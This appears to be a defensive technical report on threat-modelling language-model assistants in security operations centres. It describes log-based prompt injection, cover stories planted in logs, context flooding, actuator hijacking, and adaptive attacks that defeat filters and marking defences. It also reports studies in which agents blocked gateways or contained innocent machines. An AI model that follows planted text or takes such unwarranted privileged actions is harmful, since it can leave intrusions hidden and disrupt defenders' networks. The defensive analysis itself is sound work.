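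The attack needed an agent that could read the firewall's log and change DNS settings. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, and a different team might well have approved each one. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible set-up.

### Attacks that make defenders block themselves

Automatic defences had this weakness long before language models. *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts* (Cid, 2007) showed that an outsider could make these three popular programs block any address they chose. The programs read login records and blocked addresses with too many failed logins. An outsider could enter text that looked like part of a login record, and the programs took the address to block from that text. One program also accepted a wildcard, which made it block the whole internet.

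The programs Cid describes in *Log injection* searched for a phrase anywhere in a log line, so they also matched text that a stranger had written. A stricter pattern fixed this. A language model has no such pattern to tighten, so the check has to apply to the action the model proposes.

Nguyen tested such a check in 2026 on a working detection and response system in which a model read logs and then controlled a firewall. The attacker had no access to the SOC and could only cause activity that the system would log. Nguyen calls the attack, in which text in a log causes a harmful privileged action, "actuator hijacking". Its forms include suppressing detections, widening the damage from an action and turning enforcement against the defender.

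Without the defence, the attack hijacked the system in 3 of 8 scenarios. In one, the model blocked the network's gateway, which connects it to other networks. With the full defence, no hijacked action took effect in any scenario.

The defence requires every argument of a privileged action to come from a trusted field that the software has parsed and labelled with its source. For example, the model can block an address taken from the field where the firewall recorded the connection, but not one taken from a sentence in a username or from its own reasoning.

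The test covered only eight scenarios with one model in one deployment, and zero failures in eight is compatible with a true failure rate of about 30%. The design is more persuasive than the count, because ordinary software enforces the rule whatever the model has read. But blocking an address may still be a mistake even when a trusted field correctly shows that traffic came from it. For example, if an attacker sent traffic through a partner's network, the firewall's record would be accurate and the SOC would have a reason to cut off the partner.

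A list of protected equipment covers part of that gap. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes a system called Agent-Lock that refuses any disruptive action against the most critical machines, such as those that handle logins. It also treats any machine missing from the asset records as critical. Log text cannot change this decision, but the decision depends on the list being right.

Agent-Lock also checks the source of the evidence behind an action. When Addington switched that check off, 8 of 10 planted instructions succeeded, compared with none when it was on. This comparison is more useful as an illustration of the design than as a measurement of its effect. The cases were synthetic and run on GPT-4, and the figures are hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, where an agent with no protection had a violation rate of only 22% on a set that included the same ten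 cases.

Attackers may not need to control an agent that acts too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models tools to isolate computers, block domains and reset accounts during a simulated intrusion, and ran each model through 40 episodes.

| Model | Episodes with any containment action | Episodes with a wrong one | Actions preceded by trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first action, out of 15 |
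|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but often acted against innocent targets as well. Obvious planted commands rarely worked, but text that fitted the investigation led to a tool call containing the attacker's details in 15% to 25% of episodes.

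Most wrong actions therefore had no direct link to the planted text, but every scenario contained planted text, so the study can't show how the models would behave without it. The prompt also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Even so, an attacker could try to get the agent to take a server offline by making that server look slightly suspicious.

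### What to record for each tool

The channel inventory lists what enters the prompt. The threat model for an agent needs a second inventory, with one row for each action the agent can take. The entries below are for an imagined SOC.

| Tool | What it can do, and where | Who can influence its arguments | Can the team undo it? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the SIEM | Read every log | Anyone whose text reaches the prompt | Nothing to undo, but results may stay in stored notes | Nobody |
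| Copy a computer's memory | Read any computer, including passwords in memory | An intruder who can give a false hostname | Not once the copy has leaked | An analyst |
| Isolate a computer | Disconnect any staff laptop; software refuses servers | An intruder who can raise an alert on that laptop | Within minutes, apart from lost work | Nobody |
| Block an address | Block anything outside a protected list | Anyone who can send traffic from that address | Yes; the block also expires after an hour | The analyst on duty |
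| Close an alert | Remove any alert from the queue | Anyone who can write a convincing cover story | Only if somebody looks at it again | An analyst, for serious alerts |
| Run a script | Run any command on any computer | Anyone whose text reaches the prompt | Often not | The agent does not get this tool |

The permissions column should describe what the agent's account can do in practice, including anything it inherits from a shared account. The team can check this by logging in as the agent and trying actions that should fail. The team should also read the rows in pairs. Copying memory and opening web pages are each routine, but an agent that can do both could copy passwords from memory and send them to an outside site.

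To fill in the third column, the team identifies the source of each argument's value. A tool that isolates a computer might take the client ID from the alert and a reason from the model. Hostile text can then distort the reason without changing which computer is isolated. If the model also supplies the target, that row should include anyone who can write to the prompt.

The entry should include how long the action takes to undo and what the organisation loses in the meantime. Addington's action format has a field for a rollback plan, which the agent must fill in before it acts. The plan must not depend on anything the action disables. For example, if an agent blocks the gateway, an analyst working from home may be unable to reach the firewall to remove the block.

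The approval column should name a role and describe what that person sees. An approver who reads only the agent's summary may be relying on the attacker's version of events, so the request should show the exact target and the original evidence, with its source. Addington objects that human review of every decision removes the speed that makes agents attractive. The AI Now Institute, which got coding agents to run malicious code they were reviewing for security, warns of "prompt fatigue" among people who must approve too many requests. It is therefore best to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or could affect many people.

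The team can safely test the finished inventory by replacing each real tool with one that only records the call, as *LogJack* does. The test set should include harmless logs and old incident reports. If the agent runs a command while analysing this material, the team should fix that before working on injection.

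## How have threat models of AI systems been structured in practice?

The channel and tool inventories list what enters the model and what the model can do. A threat model has to organise that material so that the team notices what could go wrong. People have organised it around the parts of the system, the things worth protecting, lists of known attacks, layers of technology, and the attacker's goals. Each approach makes some threats easier to notice than others, and applying all five to one small system shows the differences most clearly.

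Suppose a SIEM raises an alert. Software puts the alert and ten related log records into a prompt, and a model with no tools writes a short summary. An analyst reads the summary and either opens the case or closes it. The evidence on logs and files gives good reason to expect four problems:

- A browser name contains a fake end to the log data, and the summary leaves out the attack.
- A command line describes the copying of a customer database as an approved backup, and the summary repeats the story.
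- Very long records leave no room in the prompt for the one that shows the attack.
- The summary omits an infected computer by mistake, and the analyst closes the case without reading the log.

The last problem needs no attacker, but it does the same damage.

### STRIDE, one element at a time

A team using STRIDE element by element goes through its data-flow diagram and considers only the threats that apply to each type of element. All six STRIDE threats apply to a process, such as a running program, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to a person or an outside system.

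A language model doesn't clearly belong to any one of these types. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi classified their model as a process because it handles queries and helps to plan tasks. They had also considered classifying it as a data store, which would have removed spoofing and elevation of privilege from the list of threats.

For the alert summariser, considering the six threats should lead the team to the overlong records (denial of service) and probably to the fake end of the log data (spoofing). The backup story is easier to miss, for reasons discussed below. The method doesn't cover the analyst's mistake, because the team considers whether somebody could impersonate the analyst or whether the analyst could deny having taken an action, but not whether the analyst might believe a bad summary.

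Where a team draws the trust boundaries also affects which data flows it analyses. Nagaraja and Bahsi generally left components inside a boundary out of direct analysis and concentrated on the data flows that cross one, which saves work in a diagram with 33 data flows. With this approach, the prompt needs its own boundary so that the team analyses the flow from the SIEM to the prompt, which carries the attacker's text. If a SOC draws only a single boundary around its own systems, that flow never crosses a boundary and the team will skip it.

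The healthcare study also excluded overreliance because it assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy. This kept a first study manageable, but the same assumption would exclude most of a SOC's concerns about a summariser.

### Versions of STRIDE for AI

Two different works are called STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani's, from 2021, deals with machine-learning assets such as datasets. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, translate each of the six threats into a failure of an AI system:

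| Original threat | Translation in the 2026 STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Imitating a trusted model service to collect users' prompts |
| Tampering | Poisoning the training data or the model |
| Repudiation | Losing the record of where an output came from |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data by querying the model |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing the model's safety training |

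These translations suit a company that trains or hosts a model better than a SOC that gives logs to one. In the summariser, the fake end of the log data fits under the last row only loosely. A note in a log that claims to come from an administrator no longer counts as spoofing, and the backup story doesn't fit under any row. Adding these meanings to the original ones is safer than replacing the originals.

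Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the method on a customer-service chatbot that read incoming emails. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, then stripped markup from the emails, wrapped them in tags and tested again. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. Each category had 30 trials, which can't produce some of the reported category rates, such as 85%, unless the researchers rounded them. The test is also better evidence for the tags than for the method, since a team with no threat model could have added the same tags.

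*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, to STRIDE's original six for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and interference with the model's reasoning. This is a better way to extend STRIDE because it keeps the whole original list. A team modelling the summariser would certainly consider injection, and might file the backup story under interference with reasoning. But labelling the model "A" doesn't identify which log fields an outsider can write to.

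ASTRIDE also automates threat modelling. Three models that can read images each examine a data-flow diagram and list threats, and a fourth model merges the lists. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 artificially generated examples. In one sample, training raised the number of threats that a model found from one to three. They call the results accurate, but support this with training curves and sample outputs instead of an accuracy figure. Such a tool might write a useful first draft, but it can't find data flows that are missing from the diagram.

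Shostack (2026), whose four questions many teams use, proposes in *PHANTOM-B* a separate list for the language-model parts of a system and keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole. The name stands for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases.

Over-reliance applies directly to the analyst who closes the case. Anthropomorphization, or treating the model as a person, is also a useful entry, because a developer who writes "do not trust the logs" in the prompt may expect the model to comply as a colleague would. The list has no entry for denial of service, so the team would find the overlong records only by also applying STRIDE, as Shostack intends. He doesn't report a trial of the list.

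### Starting from what the team wants to protect

Microsoft advises teams to start threat modelling with assets rather than attacks. Its examples include databases, credentials, the integrity of prompts and of an agent's actions, and users' trust in the system's output. Microsoft says teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, even though failures there cause the most lasting damage.

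For the summariser, the asset might be "the analyst learns about every computer that shows signs of an intrusion". All four problems damage that asset. The team doesn't have to decide whether the backup story counts as an injection, because a summary that repeats the story has failed either way. The model's own mistake also belongs in the threat model, since Microsoft includes accidents. Microsoft blames overreliance mainly on designs that make errors hard to spot, and a console that shows the summary without the log records makes them hard to spot.

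The team then follows the data through the running system and treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. Microsoft expects AI systems to fail more often in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. In the summariser, one such gap is the code that picks the ten related records, which determines what evidence the model receives even though nobody designed it as a security control.

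Microsoft also recommends deciding what the system must never do. A SOC might decide that a summary must never be the only reason for closing a serious alert, and the console could enforce this by requiring the analyst to open the original record. If a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm, Microsoft advises rethinking the feature instead of accepting the risk.

The method gives teams little help in imagining attacks. A team could write "correct summaries" at the top of a page and never think of overlong records. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter companion page, lists actions for several common uses but has no worked example either. It does suggest a good measure of success: whether logging reveals misuse before users report it. In a SOC, an analyst who believes a false summary would not know to report it.

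### Lists of known techniques

MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10 list known attacks, and the team checks whether each one could happen to its own system. For the summariser, this should turn up the fake end of the log data and the overlong records. It should also turn up a threat that the other methods can miss, a hostile link that the console displays as part of the summary.

The team can't learn from the OWASP and ATLAS lists which field carries the text or what the SOC would lose. The two lists also categorise risks differently. When Nagaraja and Bahsi compared them, three OWASP entries (insecure output handling, excessive agency and overreliance) had no direct equivalent in ATLAS. All three concern what software or people do with the model's answer. ATLAS now covers tool use and the display of answers, but it catalogues attackers' behaviour, so it still excludes model errors that no attacker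 caused.

Some categories overlap. Shostack points out that OWASP had separate entries for leaked sensitive information and leaked system prompts, which are both information disclosure in STRIDE. Overlap is harmless when a team uses a list as a reminder, but it can inflate the number of threats in a register.

For agents with tools, Microsoft refers teams to a separate OWASP guide, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. Little of a threat list for agents applies to a summariser with no tools, but more of it applies once the summariser is allowed to close alerts. The register should therefore state what change would trigger another review.

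These lists work best after the team has written down its own ideas, because a team that starts with the lists tends to just record other people's incidents.

### Models made of layers

Some threat models divide an AI system into layers so that analysts can consider what can go wrong at each. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes MAESTRO, which has seven layers, from the underlying AI model to the wider ecosystem of agents. SecureFlag's *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists MAESTRO among the frameworks developed specifically for AI risks. STRIDE-AI (2026) has a simpler set of five layers: the user interface, the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data sources.

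Dividing a system into layers draws attention to parts that a small data-flow diagram leaves out. The summariser's diagram may show the model as one box, but somebody trained that model, somebody hosts it, and the software around it depends on outside libraries. An attacker who compromised the training, the hosting or a library could corrupt every summary.

The backup story is harder to find this way because it passes through every layer. The attacker writes it in a data source, the infrastructure stores it, the application puts it in the prompt, the model accepts it and the interface shows it to the analyst. Each layer handles the text correctly when judged on its own, so a team that reviews the layers one by one may not notice a problem. In the five-layer version, the threats listed for data sources also concern training data, which would direct attention away from the logs.

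Shostack rates the effort of learning MAESTRO as very high and complains that it doesn't follow the four questions. He was promoting his own method and did not evaluate how well MAESTRO covers threats, so his rating is about convenience. MAESTRO's seven layers are probably more than a team needs for one summariser. They make more sense in a SOC that runs agents from several vendors, where different people are responsible for each layer.

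### Trees that start from the attacker's goal

In an attack tree, the team writes the attacker's goal at the top and works down through the ways of reaching it. An OR branch lists alternatives, any one of which is enough. An AND branch lists steps that must all succeed. Part of a tree for the summariser might look like this:

- Goal: the analyst closes the case although an intrusion happened. Any one of these is enough:
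  - The summary explains the intrusion away. All of these must happen:
    - The attacker's text reaches the prompt.
    - The model accepts it.
    - The analyst doesn't read the original records.
    - No other alert reveals the same intrusion.
  - The evidence never reaches the model. All of these must happen:
    - The attacker can create long records or many of them.
    - The software drops other records to make room.
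    - Nothing warns the analyst that records are missing.

The AND branches are useful because stopping any one step blocks that route. A team that can't make its model resist cover stories can still require the analyst to read the original records, or link the alert to others from the same computer. In Canale's tests on alerts, linking a second alert exposed the attack.

An attack tree covers only the goals the team thought of. It also tends to leave out accidents, since they have no attacker whose goal could go at the top. The team can include accidents by wording the goal as a bad outcome, as above, and adding a branch for the model's own mistakes. Large trees become hard to maintain, so it makes sense to draw them only for the few outcomes that would do the most harm.

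### Four published models as documents

One of the early public threat models came from the AI Village, a community of security and machine-learning specialists. GTKlondike published it in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* in 2023, just after OWASP had started its list. Its diagram has three boundaries, which separate the model from outside text, server functions and private data. GTKlondike listed strengths and weaknesses at each boundary under the STRIDE headings, then used them to identify seven vulnerabilities and make a recommendation for each.

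The best idea in GTKlondike's threat model, and one that has lasted, is that the boundary with the outside works in both directions, so the software should distrust the language model's output as well as its input. Other choices limit the threat model's use in a SOC. It leaves out denial of service and treats fabricated answers as a known limitation to plan around, not a vulnerability. A team that placed its SIEM on the diagram as private data would find the risk of leaking logs, but could easily miss the risk of logs that contain hostile text.

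In the second healthcare study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) added an attack tree to their analysis of the system from their earlier study. They drew eight boundaries, including separate ones for the user, the orchestrating agent, the language model and the logs. They chose three attacker goals and built the tree for the first, interfering with medical procedures. The tree gave four risks, which they scored by multiplying likelihood by impact, both on a scale of 1 to 5.

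| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted advice on medication | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The top risk is a wrong answer from the model, which the researchers' earlier study had assumed would not happen. Both studies had the same researchers and basic system, so starting from harm to patients probably explains the different result. This is one of the better reasons for a SOC to include goals in its method.

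The attack tree would mislead a SOC that copied it, because in the tree an attacker must first compromise the route to the prompt, for example by hijacking a user's account or intercepting traffic. A stranger can reach a SOC's model without doing so, by sending a web request to a monitored server. The scores are also judgements. Nobody attacked the system to test them, and Nagaraja and Bahsi leave review by medical and security experts to future work.

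Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, threat-modelled the software around the language model in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. They began with three boundaries: where data enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools and where it contacts the network. At each, they identified what an attacker controls, what privileged operation follows and which code stands between the two. They then used STRIDE to derive five categories: prompt handling, tool execution, isolation, network communication and authorisation. Each category has a yes-or-no question that a reviewer can apply to a piece of code, such as whether a requested web address is safe to contact.

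This study came closest to testing whether a threat model anticipates real problems. The researchers used 229 published vulnerability reports to write search rules for two code-scanning programs, then tried the rules on 217 later reports. The new rules found 66.8% of the later vulnerabilities with one program and 75.1% with the other, compared with 21.7% and 13.8% for the programs' existing rules. The new rules also raised many false alarms on live code. The detection rates are good evidence that a threat model tied to specific code can find flaws its writers have not yet encountered.

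The threat model by Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover the summariser's main problems. It excludes repudiation, most denial of service and any failure that depends on the model's judgement. For prompt handling, they ask whether text is safe to place among trusted instructions. Log text is never safe to place there, but the SOC has to show it to the model anyway.

*LLM in the Middle*, a review by Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), has the widest register of the four. It draws on 198 papers and applies STRIDE to four situations: developing a chatbot's model, running a chatbot on a user's device, connecting a cloud application to a model, and using a model as an assistant with tools. Each row of the register gives the STRIDE letters, a description, the OWASP number, a severity score and possible defences. A SOC could easily copy this format and would need to add only the channel, a test and an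 owner.

The scores are less useful. Moia and colleagues used version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard 10-point scale for software flaws, and also tried OWASP's Risk Rating. None of the 52 threats was critical under CVSS, while six were under OWASP's method. Many kinds of jailbreak received the same CVSS score, so a team couldn't use the scores to choose between them. Manipulating a model through a web page scored 5.9, or medium. The researchers counted only technical effects and say that their scores are interpretations. The 5.9 doesn't reflect that the same manipulation might hide an intrusion for weeks in a SOC.

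### Threat models of SOC assistants

Several 2026 research papers include a threat model of a security assistant. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) covers a system in which a language model reads alerts and recommends actions such as blocking an address. Its threat model places boundaries between the monitored computer, the SIEM, a filtering proxy, the model's provider and the program that carries out actions. The attacker's goals are to make the model follow instructions in a log, to turn an action against a harmless machine, and to extract private log data through the model's reply.

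Each arrow in their diagram shows what form the data takes at that point, from raw attacker text to an approved command. This detail is worth copying because it shows where text becomes action. The model can choose only from a short list of actions, and ordinary software writes the command, so hostile text can influence which action the model chooses but not how the command is worded.

The proxy raised the share of hostile inputs that the system recognised from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines. The median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. But the researchers made the 200 hostile inputs by taking forbidden requests from public collections, some with added disguises, and placing them inside log-like text. The test therefore doesn't measure resistance to an innocent explanation such as the backup story.

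The threat model also omits a relevant attacker goal, denial of analysis. When the proxy detects an instruction in a log, it returns a standard refusal and the model never receives the text, so an attacker could trigger the proxy on purpose to prevent analysis. If the team had listed this as a fourth goal, it would have had to decide what happens to a blocked alert.

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, describe a similar system with three domains and call the connection between the SIEM and the model's prompt the most critical boundary. In their threat model, an attacker can use logs or outside threat feeds. A false entry in a feed can have no effect until an unrelated alert causes the SIEM to look it up. They assume the attacker can write whatever an injection needs. This is a sensible worst case, but it can't help a team decide which fields to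 examine first.

The two papers share two authors but give the same parts different trust labels. Koutidis and colleagues call the SIEM's control software fully trusted and the model's provider semi-trusted. Gazani and colleagues call the SIEM semi-trusted and the model "trusted but vulnerable". Both descriptions make sense because one concerns who might break into a component and the other the text passing through it. A register avoids this confusion by recording how far each piece of data is trusted, as the channel inventory does.

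Gazani and colleagues map their threats to ATLAS but number denial of service AML.T0040, whereas ATLAS lists it as AML.T0029. Small errors like this spread when people copy mappings from papers, so a team should look up each number in ATLAS.

The model that best fits the summariser is an illustrative example from Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*. They start with an objective: nobody may downgrade, close or leave out a serious incident without enough evidence and an analyst's confirmation. They then list trusted inputs, such as detection rules, and untrusted ones, such as logs and ticket comments. Before any test, they define five failures:

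- The assistant rates a serious incident too low to be escalated.
- The summary omits relevant signs of compromise.
- The assistant recommends closing the case despite evidence of compromise.
- It starts or recommends a procedure that skips a required escalation.
- It presents the attacker's content as authoritative evidence for a lower rating.

The last criterion covers the backup story, even though all the attacks in the example contain instructions. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also distinguish successful attacks from ordinary model failures, which have no feasible attacker behind them. This helps a team send each problem to the right people, as long as the ordinary failures also stay in the register. The example includes a test plan, with repeated trials and a clean run for comparison, but no results.

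*SecureCAI* (2026) reports an attack success rate for each of its categories, including 91.6% for direct prompt injection and 68.2% for flooding the context on unprotected models. Pandey and Bhujang, by contrast, found that direct commands in logs never changed a label. A success rate in a threat register is therefore hard to interpret without the model, task and test texts used to measure it.

These are all research papers, so a company that buys an analyser still needs to ask the vendor for that product's threat model. The table compares the published threat models in this section that have a full structure.

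| Threat model | Boundaries | Form of the register | Scoring | What somebody tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village diagram | Three, all beside the model | Seven vulnerabilities with recommendations | None | Nothing |
| 2025 review | Four situations, each with its own table | One row per threat, with defences | CVSS 3.1 | Nothing; the scores are judgements |
| Healthcare case study | Eight | An attack tree and four risks | Likelihood times impact | Nothing |
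| Local agent audit | Three, refined into five | Five categories, each with a question about the code | None | Search rules, on 217 later vulnerabilities |
| SOC remediation system | Between five parties | Three attacker goals, each with a control | None | A filter, on 200 hostile and 1,000 ordinary inputs |
| AI-SOC architecture | Between three domains | Two routes, with ATLAS techniques | None | Defences, against several kinds of injection |
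| SOC assistant example | Between trusted instructions and untrusted content | An objective, five failures and the evidence required | None | Nothing; it has a test plan |

### Does STRIDE cover evidence that misleads without giving orders?

Critics of generic categories can cite the backup story, which fits none of the six threats neatly. The same is true of the failed logins that a visitor passed off as a routine test.

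A defender of STRIDE can reply that the story counts as tampering or spoofing. Spoofing fits well if the text claims to come from somebody, such as the security team. It fits less well if the text only calls the activity a backup, because the attacker is then misdescribing an event rather than posing as a person or system.

Whether the backup story counts as tampering depends on the definition. GTKlondike defines tampering as changing persistent data or data in transit. The attacker did neither, since the log accurately records a command the attacker typed. Moia and colleagues include manipulating a model's inputs, and Zhang and colleagues include untrusted text that enters a prompt. Under these wider definitions the backup story is tampering, but so is every hostile browser name, which means that calling something tampering no longer distinguishes a story from a command.

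That distinction matters because the two need different controls and tests. The usual remedies for tampering, such as access controls and digital signatures, would protect the record, but the model would still receive the cover story. In Choi's study of malware, cover stories misled Gemini but direct commands did not. A team that covered both with one row called "tampering with the prompt" and tested it only with commands could have recorded an attack success rate of zero.

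Calling the story "prompt injection" causes the same problem. Shostack's example under that heading is an expense claim with an anecdote about a grandmother who found it better to approve expenses that broke the rules. The anecdote contains no instruction, so he means the term broadly. Many developers take it to mean hidden instructions and will build filters for those.

STRIDE's categories can accommodate the threat, but they don't reliably lead a team to it. Shostack advises using PHANTOM-B to prompt ideas, not to sort them, which is sensible for STRIDE as well. The remedy is to ask, wherever attacker text enters a prompt, what harmless explanation whoever wrote that field could offer and what independent record would contradict it. For the backup story, that record might be the company's backup schedule, which ordinary software can check. The register should have separate rows for commands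 and cover stories, each with its own test.

### Choosing a structure

None of the works described here compares these structures by giving the same system to several teams, so the choice between them rests on reasoning and small examples. For a single analyser, a team can begin with the asset and what the system must never do, then draw a short attack tree for the one or two worst outcomes. Applying STRIDE to the data-flow diagram is still the quickest way to find ordinary weaknesses, such as a log that an intruder can edit. Last, the team can check ATLAS and OWASP for anything it forgot.

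The table gives a judgement of what a careful team would probably notice in the alert summariser with each structure.

| Structure | Fake end of the log data | Backup story | Overlong records | Analyst trusts a mistaken summary | Main use in a SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE by element | Yes, if the prompt has its own boundary | Easy to miss | Yes | No | Ordinary weaknesses in each part |
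| STRIDE-AI (2026) | Yes, loosely | No | Yes | No | Models that the organisation trains or hosts |
| ASTRIDE | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No | A reminder to consider agents |
| PHANTOM-B | Yes | Yes, if the team reads "injection" broadly | Only with STRIDE | Yes | A quick review of the model's part |
| Microsoft's assets first | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Deciding what must never happen |
| ATLAS and OWASP | Yes | Loosely | Yes | OWASP only | A final check and shared names |
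| Layers, such as MAESTRO | Perhaps | Easy to miss | Yes | Perhaps | Several agents with different owners |
| Attack tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a branch for mistakes | The few worst outcomes |

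## How should the threats be ranked and matched with controls?

Whichever structure a team uses, its register will probably list more threats than the team can address before launch. Teams usually rank threats by scoring each one from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then multiplying the two scores, as Nagaraja and Bahsi did for their healthcare system.

Multiplying impact by likelihood can give misleading rankings. Suppose one threat is that an agent isolates the payment server (impact 5, likelihood 1) and another is that a summary gives the wrong browser version (impact 1, likelihood 5). Both score 5, although the first could stop the company from trading and the second wastes a minute of an analyst's time.

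Microsoft objects to multiplying likelihood and impact scores for systems that run at massive scale. A failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product, so a low likelihood gives "false comfort". Microsoft suggests setting priority by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. People can handle a rare, severe failure through manual escalation and review, but a frequent one needs an automatic control.

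### When expected loss still works

Microsoft's arithmetic applies better to a vendor than to a single SOC. At 3,000 alerts a day and one model call per alert, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about once in 11 months. If an agent makes 20 calls per alert, the failure would happen about every 17 days.

A team can also keep multiplication and correct for scale by counting failures per year instead of per interaction. The expected annual loss is then the number of cases per year, times the share that go wrong, times the average loss per failure.

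This works well for a model's ordinary mistakes, which are frequent, measurable and limited in impact. If an analyser wrongly escalates 5% of 1,000 harmless alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the SOC loses about eight hours of work a day. The team can compare the cost of those hours with the price of a better model.

Ranking threats by the chance that a single attempt succeeds works badly for attacks, because the attacker decides how often to try. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The combined defences that Karanjai and colleagues tested left attacks with a success rate of 8.4%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a more than 90% chance in 27.

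Real attempts are rarely independent. In Canale's tests, the attacker got Gemini 4 to close 17% of cases on the first attempt and still only 17% after four, which suggests that only a few cases were vulnerable. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than the formula predicts.

Attackers' tools are improving quickly as well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that, without human help, these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to break into. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a criminal using the public versions might get less help. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber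 tasks leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its estimate three months earlier.

These results concern attacks on networks, so they don't give a success rate for hostile text. But Canale's attacker was a language model, and a stronger one could presumably write better cover stories. A register should therefore record when each likelihood was estimated and which model was used as the attacker.

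### A ranking rule for a SOC

Ranking threats only by their worst possible impact puts nearly all of them at the top, because almost any threat to an analyser could be the first step towards a ruinous breach. It is more useful to estimate the damage an attack could do before an independent safeguard would stop it.

A team could rank its threats as follows:

1. Assume that the model believes the hostile text, and describe the direct result. Sort the results into a few tiers, such as "an intrusion goes uninvestigated", "an investigation loses hours" and "an analyst loses minutes".
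2. Within each tier, start with the threats that need the least access and that an attacker can repeat without anyone noticing. The channel inventory already records the access.
3. Use measured success rates to choose the response. If an attack works often, the team needs an automatic control or has to remove the feature. If it seems rare, a person may be able to handle the cases, but the row still needs a plan.

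With this rule, a test result of zero can change the kind of control a team chooses, but it can't move a severe threat to the bottom of the list.

### Controls that need the model to behave

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack can't succeed. Most controls that depend on a model's judgement are probabilistic.

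The simplest control is to mark untrusted data. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, has three modes. Delimiting puts random markers before and after the text, datamarking inserts a special symbol throughout it, and encoding converts it to a format such as base64. In each mode, the model has standing instructions not to obey anything in the marked text.

A random marker makes structure harder to forge, because the attacker can't copy a marker chosen after the text was written. The other two modes change the text itself, which may be awkward when the model must examine the exact wording of a command. None of the three modes gives the model evidence that a cover story is false.

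Stricter instructions are also easy to add. One version, prompt sandwiching, repeats the analyst's request after the untrusted text so that the model is more likely to follow it. Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks, or add a filter to detect hostile text before it reaches the model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against relying on these controls. It describes attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attackers changed their text in response to the defence. In one method, a language model proposed variations, software scored them, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round.

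| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Not compared here | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | Not compared here | 71% |

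The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

These figures are close to a worst case because the search received the filters' confidence scores and had plenty of computing power, whereas a stranger who types into a username field normally gets no reply from the analyser. However, only one of the four filters, Model Armor, is proprietary, so an attacker may be able to practise on a copy of the others before sending anything to the SOC.

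The attacker does not need strange-looking text either. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that a second model acting as the attacker writes ordinary conversation, unlike older methods that produced unreadable strings. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attack texts looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag much innocent material.

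They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which include many of those found in real malware and email. A SOC should therefore use these controls to reduce the number of successful attacks, but match every severe threat with at least one control that still works when the model is fooled.

### Controls that hold if the model is fooled

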